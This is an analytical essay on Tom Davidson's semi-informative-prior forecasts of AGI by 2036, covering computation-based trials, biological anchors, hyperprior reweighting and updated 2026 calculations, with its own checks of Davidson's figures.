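The number of AI researchers has grown quickly since 1956, but the computation used in AI systems has grown far faster. By Davidson's figures, a dollar bought about 100 billion times as much computation in 2020 as in 1956, and developers had started to spend millions of dollars on a single system. If computation drives progress in AI, forecasters should perhaps count trials in computation instead of years. Davidson's highest forecasts use this method, with a central estimate of a 15% chance of AGI by 2036.

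### A trial as a 1% larger training run

Davidson defines a trial as a 1% rise in the largest amount of computation anyone has used to develop an AI system. He measures computation in basic arithmetic operations. In September 2020, the largest amount was about 3 × 10^23 operations, which OpenAI used to train its language model GPT-3 at a cost of around $4.6 million.

The definition reuses Jones's model of research, but puts the largest computation so far, C, in the place of total researcher-years:

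dA/dt = δ × dC/dt × A^φ

Under the same assumptions as for research effort, every doubling of C has the same unknown chance of yielding AGI.

This assumes that ever larger training runs are what bring AGI closer. A clever new system that uses less computation than the record doesn't count as a trial. Davidson would have preferred to count all the computation used in AI research, but he found that harder to measure and forecast, and thought the largest single run might be a reasonable stand-in. He had also tried counting falls in the price of computation, but dropped the idea because it ignores rising budgets.

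The count must start above zero, so Davidson starts it at the amount of computation that $1 would buy in 1956. The choice is arbitrary, but he finds that starting from $100 would add only about 2% to the forecast.

### Converting research into computation

Davidson has two ways of choosing a first-trial probability for these trials. One is to convert the probability he already has for research effort by assuming that one doubling of total researcher-years has the same chance of producing AGI as some number X of doublings in the size of the largest computation.

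Davidson estimates X, the number of doublings of computation that achieve as much as one doubling of research, from an OpenAI study of ImageNet, a standard test in which programs label photographs. Over seven years, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 44, or about 5.5 halvings. If research effort grew by 11% a year, it roughly doubled in that time, so one doubling of research achieved as much as about 5.5 doublings of computation. Davidson uses an X of 5.

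If technology A depends on research R and computation C as A = R^α × C^β, then X is α/β. Davidson's footnote gives the inverse, β/α, by mistake. If the two inputs combine differently, X changes as they grow, so no single value is right.

Davidson warns that 5.5 may be too low, because researchers also contribute in ways this measure doesn't count, such as inventing new kinds of model. It may also be too high, because it attributes the whole gain from better algorithms to researchers, who also needed computation for the experiments behind them.

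An X of 5 is consistent with the claim that computation drives progress in AI, because computation can contribute less than research per doubling and still contribute more overall if it doubles often enough. If research grows 11% a year, a year of it counts for as much as about three-quarters of a doubling of computation, while the computation used in the largest training runs has doubled more than twice a year since 2020.

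The forecast is easiest to work out in tenfold increases. In a typical field, where research effort grows by 4.3% a year, 299 years of growth multiply the total by about 10^5.5. With an X of 5, that is worth 27.3 tenfold increases in computation, which takes the place of N − 1 in the formula. The trials that have already failed run from a dollar's worth of computation in 1956 to GPT-3. They amount to 17.7 tenfold increases, 11 from falling prices and 6.7 from higher spending. (One of Davidson's footnotes has prices falling by 13.5 orders of magnitude instead of 11, which would make little difference.)

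For the years to 2036, Davidson assumes that the price of computation falls by another factor of 100, following a draft report by Cotra. He then tries two levels of spending. In his cautious case the largest training run by 2036 costs $100 million, which makes 3.3 tenfold increases in computation from GPT-3. In his aggressive case it costs $100 billion, which makes 6.3. The forecasts are

3.3 / (27.3 + 17.7 + 3.3) ≈ 7% for the cautious case

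6.3 / (27.3 + 17.7 + 6.3) ≈ 12% for the aggressive case

Davidson's table has 13% for the second, although a footnote uses 12%. Averaging the two cases gives him about 10%.

The cautious figure is slightly below the 8% he gets from counting research effort. From 1956 to 2020, computation grew tenfold an average of 4.4 times every 16 years, so the cautious case assumes a slowdown.

The table shows how the forecast for 2036 depends on X and on the first-trial probability for calendar years. In each cell, the lower figure is for $100 million and the higher one for $100 billion. (Davidson prints these as two tables and labels both "$100 million", but the second is for $100 billion.)

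| First-trial probability | X = 1 | X = 5 | X = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 16% to 26% | 14% to 23% | 11% to 20% |
| 1/100 | 15% to 25% | 11% to 20% | 8.7% to 15% |
| 1/300 | 13% to 22% | 7.0% to 13% | 4.4% to 8.1% |
| 1/1000 | 8.6% to 15% | 3.0% to 5.5% | 1.6% to 3.1% |
| 1/3000 | 4.4% to 8.1% | 1.1% to 2.1% | 0.58% to 1.1% |

A sceptic who starts at 1/3000 and counts calendar years gives AGI a 0.5% chance by 2036. If a doubling of computation is worth as much as a doubling of research, the same sceptic should give it 4% to 8%. With an X of 10, counting computation hardly changes the sceptic's estimate.

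### Anchors from biology

Davidson's other method is to guess how much computation AGI needs by looking at how much nature used to produce human intelligence. He works with three quantities:

- A lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 operations. This is a brain running for 30 years, or about 10^9 seconds, at Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 operations per second.
- Two weeks of running a brain take about 10^21 operations, since two weeks are about 10^6 seconds.
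- Evolution took about 10^41 operations, by Cotra's estimate of all the computation in the nervous systems of animals throughout evolutionary history.

Davidson's "lifetime anchor" assumes a 50% chance of AGI by the time the largest training run reaches 10^24 operations, again counting from 1956. On this assumption, reaching even odds takes about 18 tenfold increases in computation, compared with the 27 implied by the conversion from research effort. The probability of AGI by 2036 is then 8.9% in the cautious case and 16% in the aggressive one.

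For the evolutionary anchor, he assumes a 50% chance of AGI by 10^41 operations. He also assumes that the first AGI will need at least as much computing power as a brain, and that its developers will have to run it for at least two weeks to find and fix its faults. Under these assumptions, AGI is impossible below 10^21 operations, so failures below that level provide no evidence and the count should start there.

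That makes for a very late start. In Epoch AI's table of training runs since 2010, the first system above 10^21 operations is AlphaGo Lee, a program from January 2016 that played the board game Go. Sixty years of failure drop out of the count. Only 2.5 tenfold increases separate the new starting point from GPT-3, and evolution is 20 away, so the forecasts are

3.3 / (20 + 2.5 + 3.3) ≈ 13% for the cautious case

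6.3 / (20 + 2.5 + 6.3) ≈ 22% for the aggressive case

The evolutionary anchor assumes that AGI needs far more computation than the lifetime anchor does, yet it gives a higher probability of AGI by 2036. A forecaster using the lifetime anchor thought there was about a 50% chance of AGI by 2020, and has to lower the estimate a good deal because it didn't arrive. Under the evolutionary anchor, the trials start later, so very few have failed.

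Davidson doesn't combine the late start with the lifetime anchor. Two weeks and a lifetime are only three orders of magnitude apart, and the combination would give AGI a 50% chance of arriving within that gap. The forecasts for 2036 would then be between 30% and 50%, and he thinks the hypotheses are far too speculative to support such confidence.

Training runs soon passed the lifetime threshold. Epoch AI estimates that training FLAN, a language model that Google Research published in September 2021, took 2 × 10^24 operations. This is only weak evidence against the lifetime anchor, which had left a 50% chance that AGI would need more.

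### An equal chance for every tenfold increase

Someone might think AGI is very likely to arrive by the time a training run uses as much computation as evolution did. The semi-informative framework is poorly suited to end-points like this, so Davidson also tries a log-uniform distribution, which assigns equal probability to each tenfold increase in computation between 10^21 and 10^41 operations.

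There are 20 tenfold increases between them, so each would get 5%. Davidson reserves a 20% chance that AGI needs more than evolution's computation, which reduces each share to 4%. By 2020, training runs had already covered about 2.7 of the 20 without producing AGI. (GPT-3's figure implies 2.5, but the difference is negligible.) Spreading the probability from those over the remaining possibilities raises each share to about 4.5%. The forecasts for 2036 are then

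3.3 × 4.5% ≈ 15% for the cautious case

6.3 × 4.5% ≈ 28% for the aggressive case

His summary table rounds the second figure to 29%.

When a tenfold increase in computation fails to produce AGI, the evolutionary anchor makes the next increase look less promising, because AGI is probably harder than the forecaster thought. The log-uniform distribution uses the same two quantities but makes the next increase look more promising, because AGI must lie in the range that remains or in the reserved 20%.

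Giving each tenfold increase in computation an equal share of the probability is a strong assumption. AGI is expected by 10^41 operations because developers could, if all else failed, imitate evolution by brute force. This argument doesn't support expecting AGI at 10^25 operations, which would require a method about 10^16 times as efficient. Someone who relies mainly on the brute-force argument should put more of the probability near the top of the range, which would lower their forecast for 2036.

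### Averaging the four views

Davidson gives the four calculations equal weight:

| View | $100 million run by 2036 | $100 billion run by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Converted from research effort (1/300, X = 5) | 7% | 13% |
| Lifetime anchor | 8.9% | 16% |
| Evolutionary anchor | 13% | 22% |
| Log-uniform | 15% | 29% |
| Average | 11% | 20% |

He also weights the two levels of spending equally, which gives his central estimate of about 15%. His range is 2% to 25%. The low end comes from a first-trial probability of 1/1000, an X of 10 and $100 million of spending, and the high end comes from a probability of 1/100, an X of 1 and $100 billion.

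Equal weights put half of the total on a late start date, because the evolutionary anchor and the log-uniform distribution both begin at 10^21 operations. Davidson defends this weight by arguing that the two-week minimum is plausible if computation drives progress.

The late start also makes the estimate less sensitive to the number of virtual successes. Using half a virtual success lowers the lifetime anchor's average forecast from 12% to 9.2%, but lowers the average of all four views only from 15% to 14%. Davidson's table of final ranges gives a central figure of 13% and a high end of 22%, though he returns to 15% in his summary.

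### Evidence the recluse shouldn't have

Much of this calculation seems to break the rule that the isolated forecaster may not know how AI works or what it has achieved. The idea that computation drives progress, for which Davidson cites the computer scientist Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* and OpenAI's work on how performance improves with scale, comes from experience with AI. The value of X comes from progress measured on one AI test, and the biological anchors compare AI systems with the brain.

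Davidson admits most of this. He describes the belief in computation as an extension of what the forecaster is allowed to know. He writes that the ImageNet result is "not strictly allowed", but he uses it only to compare the importance of two inputs, not to judge how close AGI is. Readers can therefore imagine adding that one fact to the forecaster's knowledge. He says the biological anchors depart somewhat from the spirit of the project, but he kept them because they led to broadly similar conclusions, which seemed to make those conclusions more robust.

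His reply works quite well for X. Someone could know that a doubling of research is worth several times as much as a doubling of computation without knowing when AGI will arrive, and Davidson shows results for values of X from 1 to 10.

The biological anchors work less well as a check on robustness, because they raise the central estimate from about 10% to 15%. The agreement between the methods is also weaker evidence than it looks, because all four views use the same two spending forecasts and the same price forecast. They differ only in how much doubt is set against the resulting growth in computation.

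Spending is a less obvious source of the evidence the framework excludes. Davidson points out that a $100 billion training run is plausible only if earlier investments have produced promising and profitable systems. So a forecaster who learns that budgets have soared also learns, indirectly, that AI has impressed its funders. The rules allow forecasters to use figures for computation but not to make this inference, and it's hard to see how they could use the figures without being influenced by it.

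### Spending and computation by 2026

Davidson called $100 million by 2036 conservative because spending on the largest training runs had risen more than tenfold every two years between 2012 and 2018. It turned out to be very conservative, since the most advanced models already cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. That figure includes only the share of the chips' price that corresponds to the part of their working life spent on the training run, so a developer has to pay much more up front.

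The table compares the two cases with estimates from that source and from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. The yearly rates for the two cases are those needed to get from GPT-3 to the 2036 figures.

| | Cautious case | Aggressive case | Estimates of what happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run | $100 million in 2036 | $100 billion in 2036 | Hundreds of millions already |
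| Yearly growth in cost | 1.2-fold | 1.9-fold | 2.4-fold to 3.5-fold |
| Yearly growth in computation per dollar | 1.3-fold | 1.3-fold | 1.5-fold since 2023 |
| Yearly growth in the largest runs | 1.6-fold | 2.5-fold | 5-fold since 2020 |
| Operations in the largest run | 6.5 × 10^26 in 2036 | 6.5 × 10^29 in 2036 | 5 × 10^26 in the largest known run |

Computation has grown twice as fast each year as in Davidson's aggressive case. Most of the error came from underestimating budgets, which have grown much faster than in either of his cases. Chips have improved a little faster than he assumed.

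xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. Its training run is the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26 operations by Epoch AI's estimate. That is just short of the 6.5 × 10^26 that the cautious case implied for 2036, eleven years later.

Someone has probably passed it since, but developers rarely publish these numbers. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, explains why runs of 10^27 operations were slow to appear. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025. A run of that size would have used around half of them for three months, when the company also needed them to serve its users and run experiments. Chip supply is now less of an obstacle. The largest known data centre in November 2026 had the capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI, and could do the same run in roughly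 two weeks.

### When the best model isn't the largest

The same shortage of chips exposed a weakness in the trial definition. OpenAI trained GPT-5, its leading model of 2025, with less computation than GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI, the company was short of time and chips, so it chose to do as much additional training as it could on a smaller model. By Davidson's definition, GPT-5 wasn't a trial, although it was the best system OpenAI had released.

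The size of the largest training run is a good proxy for total research computation only if its share of the total stays fairly steady. That share seems to vary between companies. Epoch AI compared two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, and found that MiniMax used a larger share of its research computation for final training runs. Epoch AI considered the evidence too limited for general conclusions.

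The total Davidson wanted to count is now easier to estimate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computation five leading developers use for research, training and serving customers. A trial count would still need figures going back to 1956, but recent years contribute most of the total because computation has grown so fast.

### The first method with 2026 figures

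The following calculation, which is not Davidson's own, applies his first method to the ten years from the end of 2026 to the end of 2036, with his first-trial probability of 1/300, an X of 5 and one virtual success. It assumes that nobody has built AGI by the end of 2026 and that Grok 4's training run is the largest so far.

The initial doubt still counts as 27.3 tenfold increases in computation without AGI. The observed failures have risen from 17.7 to 20.9 because the largest training run has used over 1,600 times as much computation as GPT-3's. The forecast depends on growth after 2026. Epoch AI recommends the recent trend of four- to fivefold growth a year as a baseline, before any allowance for bottlenecks, and expects current trends to last through 2030.

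| Growth in the largest run after 2026 | Operations in 2036 | Chance of AGI, 2027 to 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Better chips only, at 1.49-fold a year | 3 × 10^28 | 3.5% |
| Fivefold a year to 2030, then better chips only | 3 × 10^30 | 7.4% |
| Fivefold a year throughout | 5 × 10^33 | 13% |

The last row, which would require a training run costing tens of trillions of dollars, is included mainly to show the limit. The middle row requires a run costing tens of billions, which is within Davidson's aggressive case.

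Even the middle row's forecast of 7.4% may be too high. Developers have been training their models for longer, which accounts for about a third of the growth since 2018. Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, and expects the leading developers to reach that limit around 2027. If runs stop getting longer and developers don't use extra chips to compensate, the forecast falls to 5.7%. Unpublished training runs matter less. If the largest run by the end of 2026 was really 3 × 10^27 operations, six times the size of Grok 4, the forecast falls only to 7.3%.

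A forecaster in 2020 who foresaw the middle path would have given AGI a 14% chance of arriving by 2036, slightly more than in the aggressive case. Six years into that sixteen-year forecast, nearly half of the trials included in it have already taken place.

The two estimates that start at 10^21 operations have diverged since 2020. The chance that the next tenfold increase produces AGI has fallen from 4.3% to 3.7% with the evolutionary anchor and risen from about 4.5% to 5.2% with the log-uniform distribution. On the middle path, the chance of AGI by 2036 is now 13% with the evolutionary anchor and 20% with the log-uniform distribution.

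## Weighting the rules to reach eight percent

The chance of AGI by 2036 is about 4% if a trial is a calendar year, 8% if it is a 1% rise in research effort, and 15% if it is a 1% rise in computation. Davidson is unsure which of these update rules is right, so he takes a weighted average. The research and computation rules use more information about what has gone into AI, which is a reason to give them more weight, but they are also more speculative. He finds these two considerations about equally persuasive and gives each rule a third of the weight, which produces a central estimate of 8% and a range of 1.5% to 16%.

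But these weights ignore how well each rule predicted the past. The three rules assigned different probabilities to AGI not arriving by 2020, so the fact that it didn't arrive is evidence about which rule to trust. Davidson's final estimate therefore uses a hyperprior, which is a set of starting weights on several update rules. The forecaster revises these weights as failures accumulate.

### Why the weights have to change

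Davidson at first thought that updating the weights was optional, and that fixed weights might even be better. He changed his mind because of a variant of his red-button example. In it, Alex thinks there is a 50% chance that the button works, in which case each press has a 50% chance of making a sound. Otherwise, the button never makes a sound. Alex keeps the weights on these two possibilities at 50% each, no matter how many presses are silent.

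Alex therefore gives every press a 25% chance of making a sound. The chance of three silent presses is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or 42%, which leaves a 58% chance of at least one sound. But Alex also believes there is a 50% chance that the button is dead. A dead button can't make a sound, so these two probabilities can't add up to more than 100%, but Alex's add up to 108%.

Anyone who bets on such beliefs can be made to lose money through a set of bets that philosophers call a Dutch book. Alex should be willing to pay $57 for a ticket that pays $100 if the button sounds within three presses, and $50 for a ticket that pays $100 if the button is dead. At most one ticket can pay out, so Alex spends $107 and gets back at most $100.

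The contradiction disappears if Alex updates after each silent press. The chance that the button works falls from 1/2 to 1/3 after one silent press and to 1/5 after two. The chances of a sound on the first three presses are therefore 25%, 17% and 10%, and the chance of at least one sound is 44%. Alex gets the same answer by multiplying the 1/2 chance that the button works by the 7/8 chance that a working button sounds within three presses.

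A forecaster with fixed weights on two rules for AGI has the same problem. Averaging the rules' forecasts for the next two years gives a different probability from averaging them one year at a time.

### Reweighting two rules

Suppose a forecaster in 1956 is torn between first-trial probabilities of 1/100 and 1/1000 and gives each a weight of 50%. Trials are calendar years, and there is one virtual success. The chance that the first n trials all fail is (N − 1)/(N − 1 + n), so the chances the two rules gave to 64 years without AGI are

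99 / (99 + 64) ≈ 61% for 1/100

999 / (999 + 64) ≈ 94% for 1/1000

The forecaster multiplies each starting weight by the matching chance and rescales the results so they add up to 100%. Since the starting weights were equal, the new weight on 1/100 is 0.61/(0.61 + 0.94), or 39%, and the new weight on 1/1000 is 61%.

Used separately, the two rules give an 8.9% and a 1.5% chance of AGI by 2036. Their average is 5.2% with equal weights and 4.4% with the new weights.

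Someone could instead weight the rules equally in 2020 and keep the 5.2%. That is consistent, but it implies that they should have put 61% on the more optimistic rule in 1956. The starting weights describe what looked plausible before any attempts to build AGI had failed. Davidson therefore warns against lowering a rule's starting weight for predicting AGI too early, since the reweighting already penalises the rule for that.

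Reweighting matters more when one of the rules is very optimistic:

| First-trial probabilities, equally weighted in 1956 | Weights in 2020 | Forecast with fixed weights | Forecast with updated weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 and 1/100 | 17%, 83% | 13% | 10% |
| 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000 | 7%, 36%, 56% | 9.5% | 5.4% |
| 1/100 and 1/1000 | 39%, 61% | 5.2% | 4.4% |
| 1/1000 and 1/10,000 | 49%, 51% | 0.82% | 0.80% |

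Davidson finds the same pattern when he mixes trial definitions. Reweighting tends to bring forecasts above 10% down to between 5% and 10% and has almost no effect on forecasts already below 5%. Rules with a late start date are an exception. They can give AGI a high chance by 2036 without having given it a high chance by 2020, so they lose little weight or even gain some.

The hyperprior also makes the forecaster's estimate fall further after failure, because failure now shifts weight towards the pessimistic rules as well as lowering the estimate within each rule. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and half a virtual success, a century of failure lowers the yearly chance to 1/500. A forecaster who splits the weight between 1/200 and 1/600 also starts at 1/300 but ends at 1/550. Raising the number of virtual successes from 0.5 to 0.65 cancels the difference, so Davidson doesn't think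 his preferred range needs much adjustment.

### The possibility that AGI is impossible

Every rule so far implies that AGI will arrive eventually if people keep increasing their efforts without limit. Davidson thinks this is too confident and adds a rule under which AGI never arrives. Under this rule, the chance of no AGI by 2020 was 100%, so updating on the failure to build it by then can only increase the rule's weight.

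With a starting weight of 20% on impossibility and the other 80% on a first-trial probability of 1/100, the weight on impossibility in 2020 is

0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.61) ≈ 29%

If the first-trial probability is 1/10, the chance of 64 failures is only 9/73, or 12%, and the weight on impossibility grows to 67%. Davidson's results for a range of values are:

| First-trial probability | Weight on impossibility in 2020 | Forecast for 2036 if AGI is certainly possible | Forecast with 20% on impossibility |
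|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 21% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| 1/300 | 23% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| 1/100 | 29% | 8.9% | 6.3% |
| 1/50 | 37% | 12% | 7.9% |
| 1/20 | 52% | 16% | 7.7% |
| 1/10 | 67% | 18% | 5.9% |

The forecast now peaks at about 8%, when the first-trial probability is around 1/33. At higher first-trial probabilities it falls, because someone who expected AGI to come quickly has more reason to conclude from its absence that it can't be built.

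Davidson finds it implausible that 64 years of failure should raise the chance that AGI is impossible from 20% to 67%. He takes this as a strong reason to keep the first-trial probability below 1/20 and a weak reason to keep it below 1/100.

The argument works best against someone who is sure that AGI is either fairly easy or impossible. Most people would also think it might be possible but very hard. If the 80% is split equally between 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000, the weight on impossibility rises only to 31%, because most of the weight lost by 1/10 goes to the two lower values. So a forecaster can give 1/10 some weight without reaching the conclusion Davidson finds implausible.

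Allowing for the possibility that AGI is impossible may also be a reason to raise the first-trial probability. Davidson chose 1/300 partly because it gives a 25% chance of AGI within a century of effort. Assigning a 20% probability to impossibility lowers that chance to 20%. Raising the first-trial probability to about 1/221 restores it to 25%, and the forecast for 2036 is then 4.0%, almost the same as the original 4.2%.

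For his central estimate, Davidson puts a starting weight of about 10% on AGI being impossible. Expert opinion and the example of the human brain are reasons to keep the weight low, but he raises it somewhat to allow for the view that AGI has so many separate parts that nobody could finish building it within a century.

### The low, central and high cases

Davidson combines all of this into three cases:

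| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability for calendar years | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Virtual successes | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Starting weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Starting weight on research effort | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Starting weight on computation | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Starting weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Start date for calendar years and research effort | 1956 | 1956 | 2000 |
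| Yearly growth of AI research | 7% | 11% | 16% |
| Cost of the largest training run by 2036 | Not used | $1 billion | $100 billion |
| **Chance of AGI by 2036** | **1.3%** | **7.5%** | **18%** |
| **Chance of AGI by 2100** | **5%** | **20%** | **35%** |

He says he set all four rows of starting weights by intuition. The other inputs have at least some argument or data behind them, though the first-trial probability also depends heavily on judgement.

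(An appendix gives 11% for the growth of AI research in the high case, where the main text gives 16%. Recalculating the case with 16% reproduces the 18% forecast, while 11% gives about 17%.)

The central case puts 30% of the total weight on computation, with 15% on the evolutionary anchor, 10% on the lifetime anchor, and 5% on the rule converted from research effort. It puts no weight on the log-uniform distribution, which had a quarter of the weight in Davidson's separate estimate for computation.

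The next table recalculates the central case from these inputs. For each rule, it shows the probability of no AGI up to 2020 and how that probability changes the rule's weight.

| Rule | Starting weight | Chance of no AGI by 2020 | Weight in 2020 | Forecast for 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 30% | 82% | 33% | 4.2% |
| Research effort | 30% | 65% | 26% | 8.0% |
| Computation, converted from research | 5% | 61% | 4% | 8.8% |
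| Computation, lifetime anchor | 10% | 51% | 7% | 11% |
| Computation, evolutionary anchor | 15% | 89% | 18% | 16% |
| AGI is impossible | 10% | 100% | 13% | 0% |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding the results gives 7.4%. The starting weights would have given 7.6%, so updating them makes little difference here, even if it matters in principle. The rules for research effort and the lifetime anchor lose weight, but the evolutionary anchor, which has the highest forecast, gains some.

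The evolutionary anchor contributes 2.8 of the 7.4 percentage points, more than any other rule, although Davidson says the calculation behind it departs somewhat from the spirit of the project. If he had divided its 15% weight equally between the other two rules for computation, the central estimate would be about 6%.

Davidson gives the central figure as 8% in his summary, 7.5% in the table of cases and 7.3% in a footnote, but the differences are too small to matter.

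To forecast as far as 2100, Davidson also assumes that after 2036 the number of AI researchers grows by 4.3% a year, spending on the largest training run stays constant, and the price of computation halves every two and a half years. Trials therefore become less frequent, and the probability rises more slowly. According to Epoch AI, his central curve gives AGI a probability of about 6% by 2030, 11% by 2050 and 20% by 2100, which leaves about an 80% chance that it arrives later or never.

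### Which inputs matter most

Davidson considers the first-trial probability the most important input. He also lists the trial definition, a late start date, and the forecasts for research and spending as major influences. The table below ranks the inputs by how much the result changes when each is varied alone, starting from the recalculated central case of 7.4%.

| Input changed | Settings | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
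|---|---|---|
| Trial definition | All on calendar years, research effort or computation | 3.7%, 6.8% or 12% |
| First-trial probability | 1/1000 to 1/100 | 4.8% to 10% |
| Cost of the largest training run | $100 million to $100 billion | 6.6% to 8.8% |
| Starting weight on impossibility | 20% to 0% | 6.3% to 8.5% |
| Growth of AI research | 7% to 16% | 6.8% to 7.8% |
| Virtual successes | 0.5 instead of 1 | 6.5% |
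| Start date for calendar years and research effort | 2000 instead of 1956 | 8.1% |

(For the last row, Davidson reports a rise of only 0.1 percentage points, from 7.3% to 7.4%. This looks too small, because he says elsewhere that the later start raises the forecast for research effort from 8% to 10%, and that rule has about 30% of the weight.)

The trial definition affects the forecast more than the first-trial probability does, contrary to Davidson's ranking. His ranking holds for any single rule based on calendar years, where raising the first-trial probability from 1/1000 to 1/100 multiplies the forecast by six. In the mixture, the same change only doubles the forecast, because the two biological anchors don't use the first-trial probability for calendar years. Even if that probability were practically zero, the anchors would keep the central case at about 3%.

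Davidson attributes the low case's forecast of about 1% mainly to its first-trial probability of 1/1000, but with the central case's other settings, that probability gives 4.8%. A forecast near 1% also requires putting no weight on computation, so a sceptic has to both expect AGI to be hard and reject the idea that computation drives progress.

The start date matters little in the central case but a good deal in the high one. If the high case counted calendar years and research effort from 1956, its forecast would be about 14% instead of 18%. Past failures lower the forecasts of optimistic rules the most, so excluding most of the failures with a later start date raises them the most.

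### What the range from 1% to 18% means

Davidson's range runs from the most pessimistic to the most optimistic combination of settings that he finds plausible. His summary calls it a "confidence interval", but it isn't one in the statistical sense. A 90% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value 90% of the time. Davidson has no such procedure, and his probabilities are degrees of belief, so there is no true value for the range to capture.

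Davidson calls the two ends of his range "reasonable bounds" and also "quite extreme", because each combines several independent inputs that all push the estimate the same way. The bounds apply to his weighted mixtures of rules, and some individual rules he takes seriously give higher figures. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, fast growth and a late start, counting only research effort gives 25%, and counting only computation gives 28%. The high case is lower because it also gives weight to calendar years and to AGI being impossible.

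The hyperprior turns uncertainty about the settings into a single number, so someone who shares Davidson's uncertainty doesn't have to choose between 1% and 18%. A forecaster who found all three cases equally plausible in 1956, and reweighted them for the failures to develop AGI since then, would arrive at 8.0%. The range is more useful as a measure of how far two reasonable people could disagree after seeing the same evidence. Readers can enter their own inputs and weights in an online tool that Tom Adamczewski built for Davidson's report.

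The outcome by 2036 may not settle such a disagreement. If AGI arrives by then, that will favour the high case over the low one by about 14 to 1, but if it doesn't, that will favour the low case by only 1.2 to 1, because even the high case gives an 82% chance that AGI will take longer.

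## Whether AI research can be modelled as repeated trials

All of these forecasts treat AI research as a series of trials with the same unknown chance of success. Taken literally, this assumption makes the first year of research the most likely year for AGI to arrive. With Davidson's central figures, the chance of AGI arriving in 1957, as estimated in 1956, is 1/300, and the chance for every later year is lower. This is because AGI can arrive in a later year only if all the earlier years failed, and each failure lowers the estimated chance of success in the next.

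But nobody could have built AGI in 1957. Researchers in 2019 had six decades of earlier results to build on and far better computers, so a year of their work was a different kind of attempt from a year of work in 1957. Epoch AI calls the assumption of a constant chance "somewhat dubious". Davidson accepts that it is unrealistic, and discusses the problem at most length in his reply to the review by Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser.

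The electric light bulb shows both a strength and a weakness of the model. Thomas Edison tested thousands of plant fibres in search of a good filament, and each test was much like a draw from an urn. But no amount of effort would have produced a light bulb in ancient Greece, and for decades before Edison, other inventors had been making bulbs that cost too much or burned out too soon. Over this longer history, the chance of success started at zero and rose as the necessary materials and knowledge became available.

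It is also unclear what a "first trial" of AI research would be. Edison's first filament test was a definite event with its own odds, but the true chance of AGI in the field's first year was practically zero and has no obvious connection to the chance in 2030. This would invalidate a direct estimate of the odds for 1957, but Davidson chose 1/300 largely because it gives AGI a 25% chance within a century of effort. The number is mostly that judgement in another form, so the objection applies instead to how he spreads the 25% over the century.

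### Starting the count later

Davidson first replies that a forecaster can choose a later start date. Someone who thinks AGI was out of reach for the first ten years can count failures from 1966. This removes ten failures and raises the forecast for 2036 from 4.2% to 16/(299 + 54 + 16), or 4.3%. Counting from 1986 gives 4.6%.

He admits that this doesn't fully solve the problem. The chance of AGI would not have jumped from zero to its highest value in 1966, and research would have remained cumulative afterwards. He also thinks that someone in 1956 who had little idea how hard AGI would be should not have expected the yearly chance to still be very low 30 years later.

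### Several parts instead of one

His second reply is to replace the simple model with one in which AGI has several parts, and researchers must finish all of them. Many definitions of AGI have this form. One might require human-level vision, language, planning and social skills, and another might require the automation of driving, teaching and consulting. A part could also be a breakthrough that AGI depends on, such as a way to learn from few examples.

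Each part has its own unknown yearly chance and follows the same update rule as before. If the first-trial probability for a part is 1/M, the chance of finishing it within n years is n/(M − 1 + n). With k parts that are independent of one another, the chance of finishing them all is

[n / (M − 1 + n)]^k

Davidson keeps the chance of AGI within 100 years at about 25%, so each part has to be easier when there are more of them. The first-trial probability for each part must be about 1% if there are two parts and about 42% if there are 100. The table shows recalculated chances of AGI over other periods, as judged in 1956, along with his forecasts for 2036.

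| | One part | Two parts | 100 parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 3.2% | 0.8% | 0.0002% |
| Within 50 years | 14% | 11% | 6% |
| Within 64 years, by 2020 | 18% | 15% | 12% |
| Within 100 years | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| **By 2036, if not by 2020** | **4.2%** | **5.4%** | **6.9%** |

Dividing AGI into parts meets the objection by making early success much less likely, but it also raises the forecast for 2036. The total probability for the century is fixed, so lowering it in the early decades raises it in the later ones. With two or more parts, the yearly chance exceeds the simple model's after 25 to 50 years. The same happens with other first-trial probabilities. Going from one part to 100 raises the forecast from 12% to 15% if the simple model starts at 1/50, and from 1.5% to 2.9% if it starts at 1/1000.

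Davidson also simulated a model in which researchers must finish the steps in order, at most one per trial. This keeps the chance of AGI low for longer and raises it more afterwards. With ten steps, the yearly chance overtakes the simple model's after about 50 years and then stays within a factor of about two of it. He suggests that anyone correcting for the simple model's unrealistic early years should multiply their forecast for 2036 by between one and two, but his own central case uses the simple model.

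The result depends on keeping the 25% fixed. Someone who has just realised that AGI has many parts might reasonably conclude that it is harder than they thought and lower the 25% first. Davidson says he had already made this adjustment. Projects such as the Moon landing also had many parts, and he chose 1/300 rather than a higher figure partly because he thinks AGI has unusually many. Lowering the estimate again for the same reason would be double counting.

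### How many parts remain

The models with several parts give similar or higher forecasts because the forecaster knows only that AGI doesn't exist yet. This means at least one part is unfinished, and possibly only one.

This makes a large difference even with two parts. Given that AGI hadn't arrived by 2020, the two-part model implies a 56% chance that researchers had finished one part and a 44% chance that they had finished neither. If one part remains, the chance of finishing it by 2036 is 16/(99 + 64 + 16), or 8.9%. If both remain, the chance of finishing both by then is 8.9% of 8.9%, or 0.8%. Averaging these two chances, weighted by the probability of each situation, gives the forecast of 5.4%.

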